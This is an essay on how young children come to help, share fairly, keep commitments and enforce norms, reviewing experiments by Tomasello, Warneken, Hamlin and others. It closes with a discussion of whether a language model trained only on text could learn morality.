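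Infants help less consistently at 14 months. Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, gave 24 younger infants the six tasks that had prompted helping before. Eighteen helped at least once, but they helped reliably only when the adult was reaching for something, and even then in 39 per cent of trials. In the spoon task, some repeated the adult's mistake of feeling around inside the hole, so they may have wanted to help without knowing how.

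Although nobody rewarded the infants during the tests, their parents may have encouraged them at home. Vaish and Tomasello review the evidence. When experimenters rewarded 20-month-olds for helping and then stopped, the children became less helpful, while children who had never been rewarded went on helping. Two-year-olds also help people who are absent and cannot thank them. But Dahl and colleagues found in 2017 that praise and encouragement increased helping at 13 to 14 months, though they had no such effect a few months later.

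So toddlers help for more than an immediate reward, but encouragement may still lead them to start helping, and habits of the kind Heyes describes could keep them doing it.

None of this helping followed joint work, so it is better evidence for early sympathy than for the claim about collaboration. However, Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, found that by three and a half, children were more likely to help another child get a reward if the two had worked together to get the helper's reward than if the helper had received it without collaborating.

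### Sharing marbles after pulling together

When three- and four-year-olds receive a windfall, they tend to keep most of it. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011) tested whether children would share more evenly if they had to work together to get the reward (*Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*).

The apparatus was a long, low box with a sliding board inside and holes at the front for the children's hands. A rope's two ends stuck out of the box, and the children had to pull both at once to bring the board within reach. Two marbles lay on each side of the board, and the children wanted them for another game. As the board came forward, a barrier slipped away and one marble rolled to the other end, so one child could reach three marbles and the other only one. The children were alone in the room. The researchers recorded whether the luckier child let the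 other have a marble, which would leave them with two each.

For comparison, the same pairs also found the board already at the front of the box, with three marbles at one end, one at the other and no rope to pull. Among 24 pairs aged two or three, the luckier child evened out the marbles more often after pulling together. If we count only the first trial in each condition, six pairs shared after joint work but not after the windfall, and no pair did the reverse. If joint work made no difference, each of the six would have been equally likely to go either way, and the probability that all six would go the same way is

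2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but others were possible. The luckier child might have thought the rolling marble belonged to her partner and given it back. Children might also share more generously whenever they have worked, and the joint work, unlike the windfall, had taken effort.

Hamann and colleagues changed the apparatus to test both possibilities with 72 new pairs. All four marbles now started in one cluster, so neither child had reason to think some of them were hers. Some pairs pulled one large block together. In other pairs, each child pulled a small block with her own rope, and the remaining pairs did no work. Every version ended with three marbles for one child and one for the other.

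Three-year-olds shared significantly more often after pulling together than after working in parallel or not working, but two-year-olds did not. The two-year-olds in the original version may therefore have shared only because they saw a marble roll away from their partner.

Three-year-olds might still have shared to keep their partner playing, since a partner who felt cheated could refuse to pull again. In a further version, 24 pairs of three-year-olds played only once. The researchers let the children see the marbles running out, and counted only those who could say that the game would be over after this turn. Children evened out the marbles in nine of the twelve pairs that had pulled together and in three of the twelve that had worked in parallel.

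The difference is large but the samples are small. Its standard error is about

√(0.75 × 0.25/12 + 0.25 × 0.75/12) ≈ 0.18

so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between 15 and 85 percentage points. The effect itself is probably real, because it appeared in all three versions and in later studies that Vaish and Tomasello cite. In one of these, preschoolers who had worked together rejected unequal shares even when they stood to get more. Children in other experiments start doing this only at seven or eight.

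Warneken and others compared food and marbles as rewards and found that children shared both, according to National Geographic's *Children share when they work together, chimps do not*.

A quarter of the pairs who had worked in parallel also shared equally, and three-year-olds give more to a child who has previously shared with them. *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (2011), the Max Planck Society's announcement of the results, therefore goes too far in calling sharing at this age "a pure collaborative phenomenon".

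### What else could explain the sharing?

Three-year-olds shared a joint reward more often than a windfall. Being told by their parents to share doesn't explain this difference, because that rule applies equally to both. Vaish and Tomasello add that three- and four-year-olds already say they should share equally, even though they usually keep more for themselves. Knowing the rule is not enough to make them follow it, but working with a partner seems to help.

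Parents may teach siblings a narrower rule, that whatever they make together belongs to both of them. This is harder to rule out because researchers would need to know what the children had heard at home, which is the kind of observation Heyes asks for.

The parallel-work condition also counts against the idea that children simply reward effort. Both children had pulled a rope, yet they shared less often than when they had pulled together. However, the conditions differed in ownership as well as cooperation. When each child pulled her own block, the one who got three marbles could think of them as hers because she had brought them in herself, whereas marbles pulled in jointly had no clear owner.

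In an interview on the child-development site BOLD, *Some basic notions of fairness are culturally constructed*, a researcher describes a task in which two children produced beads separately. Nobody told them whose beads were whose, but a child who was called away generally took only the beads she had produced. Children may therefore treat the products of separate work as "mine" and "yours", and the products of joint work as "ours".

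This is close to what Tomasello believes, but it does not require the partners to see each other as equally deserving. They might split the marbles evenly because neither has a better claim. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by assigning three marbles to one child beforehand, then having the children pull together for a set of marbles in two colours that includes those three. If children still split the marbles evenly, ownership alone would not explain their sharing.

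A partner market could have produced the same behaviour. The single-round version shows that children were not protecting their next turn. But Baumard and colleagues could say that selection gave children a habit of sharing fairly with anyone they work with, and that a child pulling a separate rope nearby is not yet a partner. The marble experiments count against a simpler market theory, in which children match rewards to effort whether they worked together or separately.

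The anthropologist Kim Hill raised a different doubt about the link to foraging. In Science News' *Kids share, chimps stash*, he called the result very important but pointed out that present-day foragers often exchange things of equal value, such as berries for firewood. Hill predicted that three-year-olds could barter this way too. If so, working together on one task would be only one of several situations that prompt young children to be fair.

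### Staying with a partner

Early evidence on commitment comes from games that an adult interrupts. In a 2006 study by Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, 18- and 24-month-olds learned four tasks that each took two people. In one, one person pushed up a cylinder and held it there while the other took an object out. In another, two people shook a cloth to make a toy bounce. When the adult suddenly stopped, every child tried at least once to bring him back, for example by pointing at the apparatus or putting it in front of him.

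Vaish and Tomasello report that toddlers try to bring a partner back even when they could finish the task alone, so they don't want the partner merely to keep the game going. But they may just enjoy the company. In a 2009 study by Gräfenhain and colleagues, two-year-olds were about as likely to re-engage an adult who had only played alongside them as one who had explicitly agreed to play with them. Three-year-olds distinguished between the two. Trying to re-engage a partner is therefore poor evidence of commitment in children under three.

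It is better evidence of commitment if a child keeps working after getting her own reward. In Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello's 2012 experiment, 48 children, aged two and a half or three and a half, worked an apparatus in pairs. One child in each pair got her reward early. The older children kept working until their partner had a reward too, although they had nothing more to gain. The younger children were about as likely to help whether or not the partner had helped them.

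Gräfenhain and colleagues also found that three-year-olds who had agreed to play with an adult took leave of their partner before going off to something else that drew them away. However, these children had both made an agreement and played together with the adult, while children in the comparison condition had done neither, so the result could be due to the agreement, the joint play or both.

Later experiments suggest that agreement matters more at this age. Kachel and Tomasello (2019) offered three- and five-year-olds bribes to desert a partner. Both age groups showed some commitment, but only the five-year-olds clearly understood that depending on each other creates an obligation even when nobody has said so. Vasil and Tomasello (2022) report that three-year-olds also protest more when a partner breaks an explicit commitment than an unspoken one. A promise can affect children's behavior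 even without a shared game. In an experiment described by Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), three- and five-year-olds kept at a boring cleaning task longer if they had promised an adult they would do it.

These findings fit Bratman's suggestion that obligation comes from assurances better than they fit the idea that collaboration itself makes three-year-olds feel committed. Tomasello can reply that a joint commitment is an agreement by definition, and that young children need to hear one stated explicitly before they can recognise it in a partner's behaviour.

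When a partner breaks a commitment, three-year-olds react differently depending on the reason. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2017), in *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, had 72 pairs of children agree to play a game in which they "fed" marbles to an elephant. The game always stopped partway through. If the partner quit on purpose, the other child protested that she was doing wrong, became upset and later told on her. If the partner did not know how to play, the child taught her. If the apparatus broke, the child blamed the apparatus.

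The game stopped in every case, so frustration cannot explain why the children reacted so differently. They held the partner responsible only when she could have carried on. But the experiment doesn't show where they learned this distinction, which kindergarten teachers also make when they ask, "Did she do it on purpose?"

A more recent experiment, reported in *Effects of “We”-framing and partner number* (Vasil, Provençal and Tomasello, 2024), produced an awkward result. In it, 48 two-year-olds and 48 three-year-olds played a dull game with one or three puppets over a video call. The puppets described the game as something either "we" or "you" were doing. After every second turn, an experimenter appeared with a more exciting toy and invited the child to play with it.

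Vasil and colleagues found that two-year-olds stayed in the dull game longer after hearing the word "we", especially with three puppets, while three-year-olds readily left whichever word they heard. The researchers had expected "we" to keep the three-year-olds playing longer and to have no effect on the two-year-olds. Nearly all the children left eventually, and in about three quarters of the trials the researchers analysed, they left at the first invitation.

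If commitment begins at three, the three-year-olds should have responded, not the younger children. But leaving hardly let the partners down in this experiment. The experimenter had told the children beforehand to come back whenever they liked, and when a child accepted the invitation, the puppets said "Okay, let's go!" and came along. The three-year-olds may have understood that their partners didn't mind. A better test would have the partner object, or at least stay behind.

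### Children in other societies

The children who shared marbles were German. *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) compared how German, Hai||om and Samburu children divide the rewards of joint work when one partner has contributed more. The Hai||om of Namibia are an egalitarian people who live partly by gathering wild food, and the Samburu of Kenya are herders whose elders hold authority. The children in the 2015 study were between four and eleven years old, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Fair Is Fair, But Not Everywhere*.

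German children divided the rewards exactly in proportion to what each had produced. Hai||om children shared more equally than the other groups and gave only a little weight to merit, while Samburu children gave it none. Schäfer and colleagues concluded that some basic notions of fairness are cultural norms rather than universal human intuitions.

The German results match what the market theory predicts for partners of unequal skill. The Samburu results fit neither that theory nor Tomasello's. According to the BOLD interview, Samburu children shared the most unequally of the three groups even when both partners had contributed equally. Equal partners in a joint task should be especially likely to see each other as equally deserving.

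Tomasello can say that children over three have begun to learn local norms, so Samburu children may already be following their elders' example. This fits his timetable, but it also means that a few years of upbringing can override any initial tendency to share equally.

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, instead tested children who had not worked for anything. In each of 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15, one child decided whether to accept an unequal division of sweets. If the child pulled a green handle, both children got the sweets in front of them. If the child pulled a red one, all the sweets fell into a bowl and neither got any (Harvard Gazette). In some trials the deciding child stood to get one sweet and the partner four, and in others the reverse.

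By middle childhood, children in all seven societies turned down offers that gave them less than their partner. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did children also turn down offers that gave them more, and they began doing so at a later age. A child had to give up four sweets to reject the larger share, but only one to reject the smaller. Rejecting the smaller share also requires no concern for the partner, so it is weak evidence of fairness even though it appeared in every society.

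Warneken, who worked on the study, suggested in *A focus on fairness* (2015) that adults in those three countries may push children to reject an advantage early, while people elsewhere may come to do so as adults. The results do not contradict the marble experiments, because the children had not worked for the sweets. They suggest that when children have not worked together, their willingness to give up an advantage depends heavily on where they grow up.

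Zeidler, Herrmann and colleagues (2016), in *Taking turns or not?*, gave 168 pairs of five- to ten-year-olds a problem in which they could share a resource equally only by taking turns. Almost all the German pairs took turns immediately. Among Samburu and Kikuyu pairs, one child usually monopolised the resource in the first trial. Equal division is therefore not the first solution that occurs to school-age children in every culture.

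None of these three studies tested children under four or compared joint work with parallel work. A Samburu child who lets her partner take most of the beads at eight might have split the marbles evenly at three.

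## Are moral evaluation and norms built in or learned?

If Samburu children come to divide beads as their elders do, they must be able to learn a local standard. It is less clear whether they are born with a liking for those who help, a readiness to look for rules, or neither. To find out, researchers have shown babies scenes of helping and hindering, and have let two- and three-year-olds watch someone break a rule.

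### The helper and the hinderer

Much of the case for an inborn moral core goes back to one small experiment. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. In some scenes a second shape pushed the climber up, and in others a third shape pushed it down. The infants watched until they lost interest. An experimenter who did not know which shape had done what then put the second and third shapes within reach. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the one that had helped. If infants had no preference, all 12 six-month-olds would pick the same shape in only about one in 2,000 such experiments.

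Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the hinderer. They had no preference when the shapes pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill. Woo and colleagues report that three-month-olds looked longer at a neutral shape than at the hinderer, but equally long at the helper and a neutral shape. A dislike of hinderers may therefore develop before a liking for helpers.

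Pushing up and pushing down also look different, so we can't conclude from one pair of scenes that infants care about help. Hamlin and Wynn therefore varied the story. In one version, a puppet lost its ball and another puppet either gave it back or took it away. In another, a puppet struggled to open a box with a toy inside, and a second puppet either opened the lid or slammed it shut. Five-month-olds reached for the helpful puppet in both cases, but not when a mechanical claw received the help.

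Other laboratories had less success finding a preference for helpers. Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the original climber bounced when it reached the top, and found that infants chose whichever character appeared when the climber bounced. Hamlin answered in 2015 that Scarf's climber did not look steadily at the summit, so infants had little sign of its goal. In her own comparison, infants preferred the helper only when the climber looked uphill. Two other teams repeated the box scene with nine-month-olds and the hill scene with 15-month-olds, and neither found a preference.

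### The large replication

To settle the matter, 37 laboratories on five continents ran the same test, with the procedure and analysis fixed in advance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports this project, ManyBabies 4, which Kelsey Lucca led and in which Hamlin took part. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and could use the results of 567. Among infants who saw the climber, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. Among those who saw an inanimate object instead, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 per cent, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

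About 300 infants saw the version with the climber, so the standard error of the first figure is roughly

√(0.5 × 0.5/300) ≈ 0.03

and the true proportion probably lies between 44 and 55 per cent. That excludes anything like the original result for this version of the scene, and also a preference as modest as two infants in three. The loss of 44 per cent of the infants is a weakness, but it could hide a preference only if the excluded babies liked helpers much more than the others did.

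Earlier results may have looked more consistent than they were. In a meta-analysis that predates ManyBabies 4, Margoni and Surian found signs that published studies exaggerated the effect, and they suspected that some experiments with 16 infants had gone unpublished. In an experiment of that size, at least 13 infants have to choose the helper for the result to be statistically significant. If 64 per cent of all infants prefer helpers, that will happen only about 12 per cent of the time. A long run of significant results from such small groups is therefore unlikely unless the preference is very strong or non-significant results went unpublished.

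*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis that defends the finding in response to the failed replication, combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers up to 32 months old. On average, 64 per cent preferred the character who helped, comforted or acted fairly, with a margin of error from 61 to 68 per cent. The preference hardly varied with age or the kind of scene, and this time there was no sign of publication bias. But studies with more infants found smaller effects, and results differed between live shows and films.

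ManyBabies 4 used films so that every laboratory would show the same thing. Defenders can fairly object that a film may not hold a baby's attention as well as a puppet show does. Tan and Hamlin also found that infants looked longer at the helper after 12 videos of helping and hindering but not after six, so repetition may matter. But the link between sample size and effect would also appear if small studies were published mainly when they found the effect. To separate these explanations, the same laboratories would have to randomly assign infants to a live show or a film, in groups as large as those of ManyBabies 4.

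### Newborns

The strongest new evidence for the moral core comes from much younger babies. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested infants about five days old at a hospital in Catania. Each baby sat on a parent's lap facing a screen where two short films looped side by side for up to a minute at a time. The characters were faceless grey balls. In one film, a ball twice moved up a slope and slid back, and then a second ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball came from above and pushed it to the bottom.

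The newborns looked at the helping film for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering film for 30.1 seconds. Fourteen of the 18 looked longer at helping. Another 18 babies saw the same pushes applied to a ball that never moved by itself, and their looking times did not differ significantly between the two films. The team then registered its plan and repeated the social version with 18 new babies, who looked at helping for 45.2 seconds on average and at hindering for 28.2. Again, 14 of the 18 looked longer at helping. In a simpler experiment, newborns also preferred watching one ball approach another to watching it back away.

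Experience is a poor explanation of these results, because a five-day-old has seen almost nothing that resembles one ball pushing another up a slope. Hamlin, a co-author, told UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts* that the finding "could be telling us something really important about human nature".

It is much less certain that the babies were responding to help. A helping ball continues the first ball's movement, whereas a hindering ball reverses it. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that newborns may simply prefer to watch agents whose movements agree. The control films can't rule this out, because the inert ball in them starts no movement for the other to continue. Even with the control films, babies looked longer at the downward push in the first trial (22.8 seconds against 12.9), although the difference in total looking time over both trials was not significant. So the direction of a push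 may matter to newborns for reasons unrelated to anyone's goal.

About 78 per cent of newborns looked longer at helping, but only half of the older infants in ManyBabies 4 reached for the helper. These results seem to conflict, since a preference that is clear at five days should not disappear by six months. Both could be correct, because the newborns watched events while the older infants chose between characters. But in that case the newborn study does not support the earlier finding that infants prefer helpers when choosing between characters. Finding one event more interesting to watch is also different from judging that one character is better than another.

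A different film could test whether newborns respond to help or to matching movement. Suppose a ball tries to move right but a gate blocks its way. The helper moves left to drag the gate open, while the hinderer moves right, like the first ball, and pushes the gate shut. If newborns in several hospitals still looked longer at the helper, matching movement could not be the reason. All the babies so far were Italian, and the team repeated only the social films because its first author had lost access to newborns.

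Woo and colleagues can still cite an average preference across many scenes, and infants' responses to intentions late in the first year. But they can no longer rely on the best-known demonstration, or be confident that the preference is strong or easy to find. Infants now seem more likely to be telling friendly from unfriendly encounters than making moral judgements.

### Children who correct a puppet

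By the age of three, children clearly notice when somebody does something wrong. The standard test comes from *The Sources of Normativity*, in which Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds simple new games. A puppet then asked to join in and broke a rule of the game. In a control version, the puppet did the same thing where it broke no rule. The researchers recorded whether the child protested, criticised the puppet or showed it how to play.

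Both age groups protested more often when Max had made a mistake. His movements were the same in both versions, so the children were not just reacting to something odd. Three-year-olds were more explicit about the rule, saying in effect that the game doesn't go like that. Two-year-olds' protests were more likely to sound like orders, which fits the idea that "No!" at this age can express a wish rather than a standard. But the two-year-olds still distinguished the mistake from the identical harmless act, so some grasp of rules appears earlier than Tomasello usually dates the change.

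The age difference is clearer when the offence would harm someone. Federico Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello found in 2011 that two-year-olds protested when a puppet took their own things, while three-year-olds also protested when it took someone else's. Amrisha Vaish and two colleagues found that same year that three-year-olds objected when one puppet started destroying another's drawing or sculpture, and that they told the victim what had happened.

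Children seem to care more about helping the victim in such cases than about making the culprit suffer. Katrin Riedl and colleagues reported in 2015 that three- and five-year-olds who saw a puppet take another's goods preferred to return them to the owner if they could. The chimpanzees in Riedl's earlier work did not punish on another's behalf, so young children's willingness to intervene for someone else is one of the clearer differences between them and apes, whatever its source.

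In the laboratory, though, the child is correcting a puppet, and an adult who has just taught the rules is usually sitting nearby. A child who says "not like that" risks nothing and may expect approval. Her protest is good evidence that she knows the rule and thinks it applies to the puppet, but weaker evidence that she would defend it against a bigger child.

### Rules that nobody taught

Teaching a game by name can suggest to children that there is a right way to play it. Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016) removed this hint in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*. Three-year-olds saw an adult perform one brief action with unfamiliar objects. The adult said and did nothing to suggest a rule. When a puppet then handled the objects differently, the children objected, as though the adult's action were the correct one. They were less likely to object if the adult had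 not seemed to act on purpose.

The title calls three-year-olds promiscuous because they found a rule where there was none. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that children readily infer what people ought to do from what people do, without waiting for instruction.

Children object to harm whatever group the offender belongs to, but they are more selective about enforcing the rules of a game. In a 2012 experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, three-year-olds corrected mistakes in a game only when a member of their own group made them. They did not seem to think an outsider who played differently was doing anything wrong. This fits Tomasello's claim that children see conventions as "ours". It also fits Partington and colleagues' statistical account, if these children had mostly seen adults correct members of their own group.

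### Enforcement and sharing across societies

Most of these children were German. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, some of them small rural communities. Each child learned how to sort a set of objects and then watched another child do it. In the critical pairs, the second child had learned a different rule, such as sorting by shape instead of colour, and so seemed to the first child to be making mistakes.

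Across the eight societies, observers intervened more often when the other child seemed to break the rule than when he followed it. They varied in how often they intervened and in how they did it. Some gave verbal orders or explanations, while others pointed or moved the objects themselves. The more an observer intervened, the more likely the other child was to adopt the observer's rule. Because the children were interacting with real peers who could answer back, the study also removes some of the doubt about puppets. It cannot show how enforcement begins, because five-year-olds have already had years of correction from other people.

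Children begin to enforce rules before their own sharing follows local standards. In a 2013 study of six societies, Bailey House and colleagues found that younger children in every society became less willing with age to give up a reward so that another child could have one. In middle childhood, sharing began to differ between societies as children started to behave like the adults around them. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House et al., 2020) suggests a possible reason from the later experiment with recommendations from local adults. Children's responsiveness to those recommendations grew in a similar way everywhere, over the same years in which their sharing began to diverge.

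So a child can correct someone else's game at three and still not follow her neighbours' views of sharing in her own choices until several years later. Part of the gap must be because she can tell a puppet it is wrong without giving anything up, but following a norm of sharing means handing over a sweet. Children may also need time to learn the local standard when adults do not state it on a video.

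The delay is a problem for Sripada and Stich's model if obedience and enforcement have the same innate source. They could reply that the motive is present from the start but selfishness outweighs it. To test this, researchers would have to measure both behaviors in the same children, using the same rule and requiring a similar sacrifice for each.

### The same results, read in two ways

Researchers who believe in an evolved readiness for norms stress that three-year-olds can infer a norm from a single action by a stranger, without praise, blame or the word "should". Children on different continents also correct one another, although adults raise them very differently.

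A sceptic such as Heyes can accept all of these findings and explain them by what the children had learned beforehand. Suppose adults correct a toddler five times a day. Between her first and third birthdays she will hear about 3,650 corrections. Many will come after she does something differently from how an adult has just done it, and few will concern things an adult did by accident. She could learn from this that deliberate actions tend to follow rules. She could then suspect a new rule after seeing a single deliberate action, even though nobody in the experiment had taught her one.

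Nor does the children's excess of zeal decide the matter. Let p be the probability that a rule exists, L the loss from breaking a real rule, and c the loss from following one that does not exist. It is better to assume that there is a rule whenever

p × L > (1 − p) × c

If breaking a real rule is ten times as bad as obeying an imaginary one, a child should assume a rule exists whenever the probability that it does exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Natural selection could have given children this caution. They could also learn it from a few years of scoldings, because a child who does as the adults do seldom gets into trouble for it.

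The similarity between societies is just as ambiguous. Adults in every society object to some of what children do. If all children are corrected, they may all learn to correct others, and if the style of correction varies from place to place, they should copy the local style. Kanngiesser and colleagues found roughly this pattern. But learning less easily explains why children so reliably correct others when parents differ greatly in how much they explain and how often they intervene. Heyes's account also depends on how many corrections children receive and what those corrections are about.

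### What would separate the views

Defenders of the learning account have to give up the idea that children need an adult to teach them each norm, because children can supply a rule themselves. Heyes must explain this through general expectations that children picked up earlier. If the newborn result holds up in a larger sample with better controls, she will also have to accept that newborns pay some attention to how others interact before they have any relevant experience, though this attention would fall short of a norm.

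Agreement between societies does not prove that norm psychology is innate when the youngest children compared are four or five. Supporters of an evolved norm psychology need evidence from the years in which the ability first appears.

The evidence fits Tomasello's timetable fairly well, except for the two-year-olds who could already tell a mistake from a harmless act. It supports his explanation of the timetable less well. In the puppet experiments, an adult showed the child what to do, with no joint hunt for a reward or commitment between equals beforehand. The results show that children treat conventions as binding on their group, as his second step requires, but not that this attitude grew out of obligations between partners.

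Children who see plenty of deliberate action but receive less comment on it would provide a better test. Many deaf children have hearing parents who are only beginning to learn sign language, while deaf children of deaf parents have fluent conversation from birth. Researchers could film both groups at home from age one to three and count corrections, explanations and episodes of joint play. At three, each child would watch an adult perform a single unexplained action and then see a puppet do something else. The researchers would treat gestures and attempts to stop the puppet as protest, so that children who know fewer signs were not at a disadvantage.

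If children have an evolved readiness to find norms, both groups should object at about the same age. On Heyes's account, children who have received fewer corrections and explanations should object later or less often. Tomasello would expect joint play to predict children's protests better than how much adults comment. The groups would also differ in other ways, since children who get little early conversation are often slower to understand what other people think. Hearing parents also correct children by frowning, shaking their heads and pulling a child's hand away, so the films would have to record these corrections as carefully as the signed ones.

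## What the theory implies about learning morality from text

A deaf child whose parents are only starting to sign has little access to language but still plays with other people every day. A language model in pretraining processes far more written comment on right and wrong than a child could hear in a lifetime, but it never plays with anyone, shares a meal or waits for a partner who is late. If Tomasello is right about where morality comes from, this lack of interaction ought to limit what the model can learn. How serious the limit is depends on what a moral learner is supposed to acquire.

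### One broken promise

Suppose Ana promises to drive her neighbour Ben to a hospital appointment but goes to lunch with a friend instead, and Ben misses the appointment. Someone learning about morality could acquire four different things from cases like this.

One kind of knowledge is knowing what people approve of. A learner can know that most people think Ana did wrong without having an opinion of his own, just as a tourist can know that the locals take their shoes off indoors without having an opinion about the custom.

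Another ability is judging new cases by the considerations that matter. Perhaps Ana stayed away because her son had fallen ill, or because Ben had told her that his sister would drive him. A learner with this ability can tell that either fact would change the verdict, and why. In the first case her son's need was more urgent than Ben's, and in the second Ben was no longer relying on her. The learner can also tell that it makes no difference whether the appointment was on a Tuesday or a Thursday. A learner who only remembers past verdicts has to guess when a case is new.

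A learner may also be moved by these considerations. Over lunch, Ana remembers that Ben is standing outside his house. If that matters to her, she leaves, or at least feels bad about staying, even though Ben would believe any excuse she gave. Someone else could judge the case perfectly without being moved at all.

Finally, a learner may become a partner who can make commitments and answer for them, as in the second-personal morality of Tomasello's hunters. Ana's promise entitled Ben to expect something of her in particular. If she breaks it, he can complain, she can explain or apologise, and he can decide whether to rely on her again. Ana must remember what she promised, still be around to keep it, and accept that the complaint is addressed to her. Reading about the promise does not place a reader under any obligation to Ben.

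People can have some of these without the others. A toddler who hands a stranger his clothespin may be moved by his need long before she can judge an unusual case. An advice columnist can judge well but be a bad friend.

The differences matter when people ask whether a machine has learned morality. "Moral performance" means producing morally appropriate outputs for any reason, while "moral competence" means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A system can often perform well just by knowing what people approve of. To be competent, it must at least be able to judge by those considerations, and if it acts on people's behalf, they must also guide its actions.

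### What Tomasello says about artificial agents

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that people who want to make AI more human-like could benefit from studying biological agents and their evolution. He writes in the abstract that humans' animal ancestors had a series of qualitatively different and increasingly complex "agentive architectures", and that humans then formed shared agencies and coordinated them through language.

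An agentive architecture is roughly the way an organism organises its goals, decisions and self-control. In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello describes agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, choose how to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their actions work. He distinguishes four types of agency. The first vertebrates had goal-directed agency, early mammals had intentional agency, apes later developed rational agency, and only early humans developed shared agency.

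Language comes late in this sequence, and it coordinates creatures that already have their own goals. Developers of language models work in nearly the reverse order, starting with language and training the system to pursue tasks afterwards. This contrast is an inference from Tomasello's sequence. He mentions neither morality nor learning from text in the abstract.

In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Tomasello explained why he thinks language came late. He said that when he asks critics for a better explanation of what makes humans different, they only ever offer language. He answers that language requires people to understand other minds and be willing to share information for someone else's benefit, and he calls it an outgrowth of shared intentionality. He thinks a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have nobody to talk to and would not invent a language, or any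 mathematics much beyond what chimpanzees can do. He compared private thinking to a jazz musician playing alone in his apartment, who learned jazz from others and plays an instrument that other people perfected.

### The argument against text

Tomasello's theory of morality suggests an argument about machines that learn only from text:

1. Human morality rests on shared intentionality and on people's need for one another.
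2. Both come before the norms that people write about, in prehistory and in each child's life.
3. Text records those norms and what people say in applying them, but reading it does not give a learner shared intentionality or make the learner need anyone.
4. A learner that has only text therefore gets the results of human morality without their basis.

The first two premises are Tomasello's. The third premise and the conclusion are a reconstruction of what someone who accepts his theory might say about text.

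This conclusion implies that a text-trained system must lack morality only if the results do not work without their basis. Some results do: a woman who inherits a house did none of the building, but the house keeps the rain out just as well. Ana's standing as a partner plausibly does need its basis, because Ben's trust depends on what she is like and what she stands to lose, but it is much less plausible that knowing people disapprove of what she did needs one.

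Tomasello's work on children gives the third premise some support. He argues that learning alone cannot explain development, because if it did, children could learn anything at any age, and they cannot. If a two-year-old can hear "We don't hit" every day without taking it as a norm, the sentence itself does not supply the ability to understand it as one.

*Shared worlds, shared minds*, an article on how to develop physically and socially embedded AI, argues that organisms learn what matters to them partly by sensing their bodies' internal states, and use this feedback to guide what they do. What is good or bad for the organism is therefore part of its picture of the world from the beginning. Infants also exchange looks and gestures and take turns with other people before they can speak, and their language later builds on these exchanges. The article contrasts this with the passive way language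 models learn. On this view, a model could learn that missing an appointment is bad for Ben, although nothing is good or bad for the model itself. It could still know what people approve of, but it is hard to see why that knowledge would motivate it.

### Must every learner repeat the history?

The obvious reply is that how something began does not settle what a later learner needs. Someone had to sail along a coast to draw the first chart of it, but a later sailor can use the chart to avoid the rocks without repeating that voyage.

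This reply is weaker against Tomasello's theory than against a purely historical one, because he thinks children still need shared intentionality today. But the evidence from children shows, at most, that a human child must be able to share goals before she can understand norms. It doesn't settle whether a system that learns differently, and from far more examples, could come to understand them by another route.

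Tomasello's view of language adds to the difficulty. If every learner needs shared intentionality to learn language, then a system that has learned to use language must have acquired something like it, and the third premise is false. If a system can learn to use language without shared intentionality, then it can learn a skill that humans acquire only with shared intentionality, and it might learn morality in the same way.

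Tomasello could respond that a language model only reproduces the results of a skill that billions of people had to have first. This is a fair point, but it leaves open where a copied skill breaks down. Many jazz musicians have learned solos by copying records, but they had usually played with other people as well. A musician who knew only the records might be lost when the drummer changed the rhythm. Morality learned from text is most likely to break down in unusual cases and in situations where someone else's response changes what one ought to do next.

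### How much morality people put into words

The third premise also describes text too narrowly, because people write down much more than rules. If Ben emails a friend about the missed appointment, he may say that Ana could at least have phoned. The friend may take her side until he hears about the lunch. Novels, court records and advice columns preserve many exchanges like this, including which excuses people accepted and which made matters worse. *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, a Duke University dissertation that traces both language and morality to shared intentionality, lists ways people use language to initiate, preserve and revise their morality, and notes that even young children do so. Someone who accepts Tomasello's theory should therefore expect text to contain a good part of the moral practice itself.

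A learner could pick up much of morality from text if Heyes is right that people's reactions reveal norms, or if Nichols is right that learners infer a rule's scope from the violations they see. Text contains far more reactions and violations than any child encounters, but it is a biased sample. People rarely write about promises that were kept, and someone who feels guilty in private may never tell anyone. A learner who reads text also sees protests addressed to other people and doesn't have to answer them.

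In *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much moral language children hear and use. They took 384,695 utterances by English-speaking children aged one to six, and 626,407 by their caretakers, from a public collection of transcribed conversations. They searched these for about 2,000 words that signal concern with care, fairness, authority, loyalty or purity, the five "foundations" on which one influential theory bases moral judgement. Some of these words also have non-moral meanings, such as "fair" for a fairground, so adults judged 1,371 of the utterances for moral relevance, and the researchers used their judgements to classify the rest automatically.

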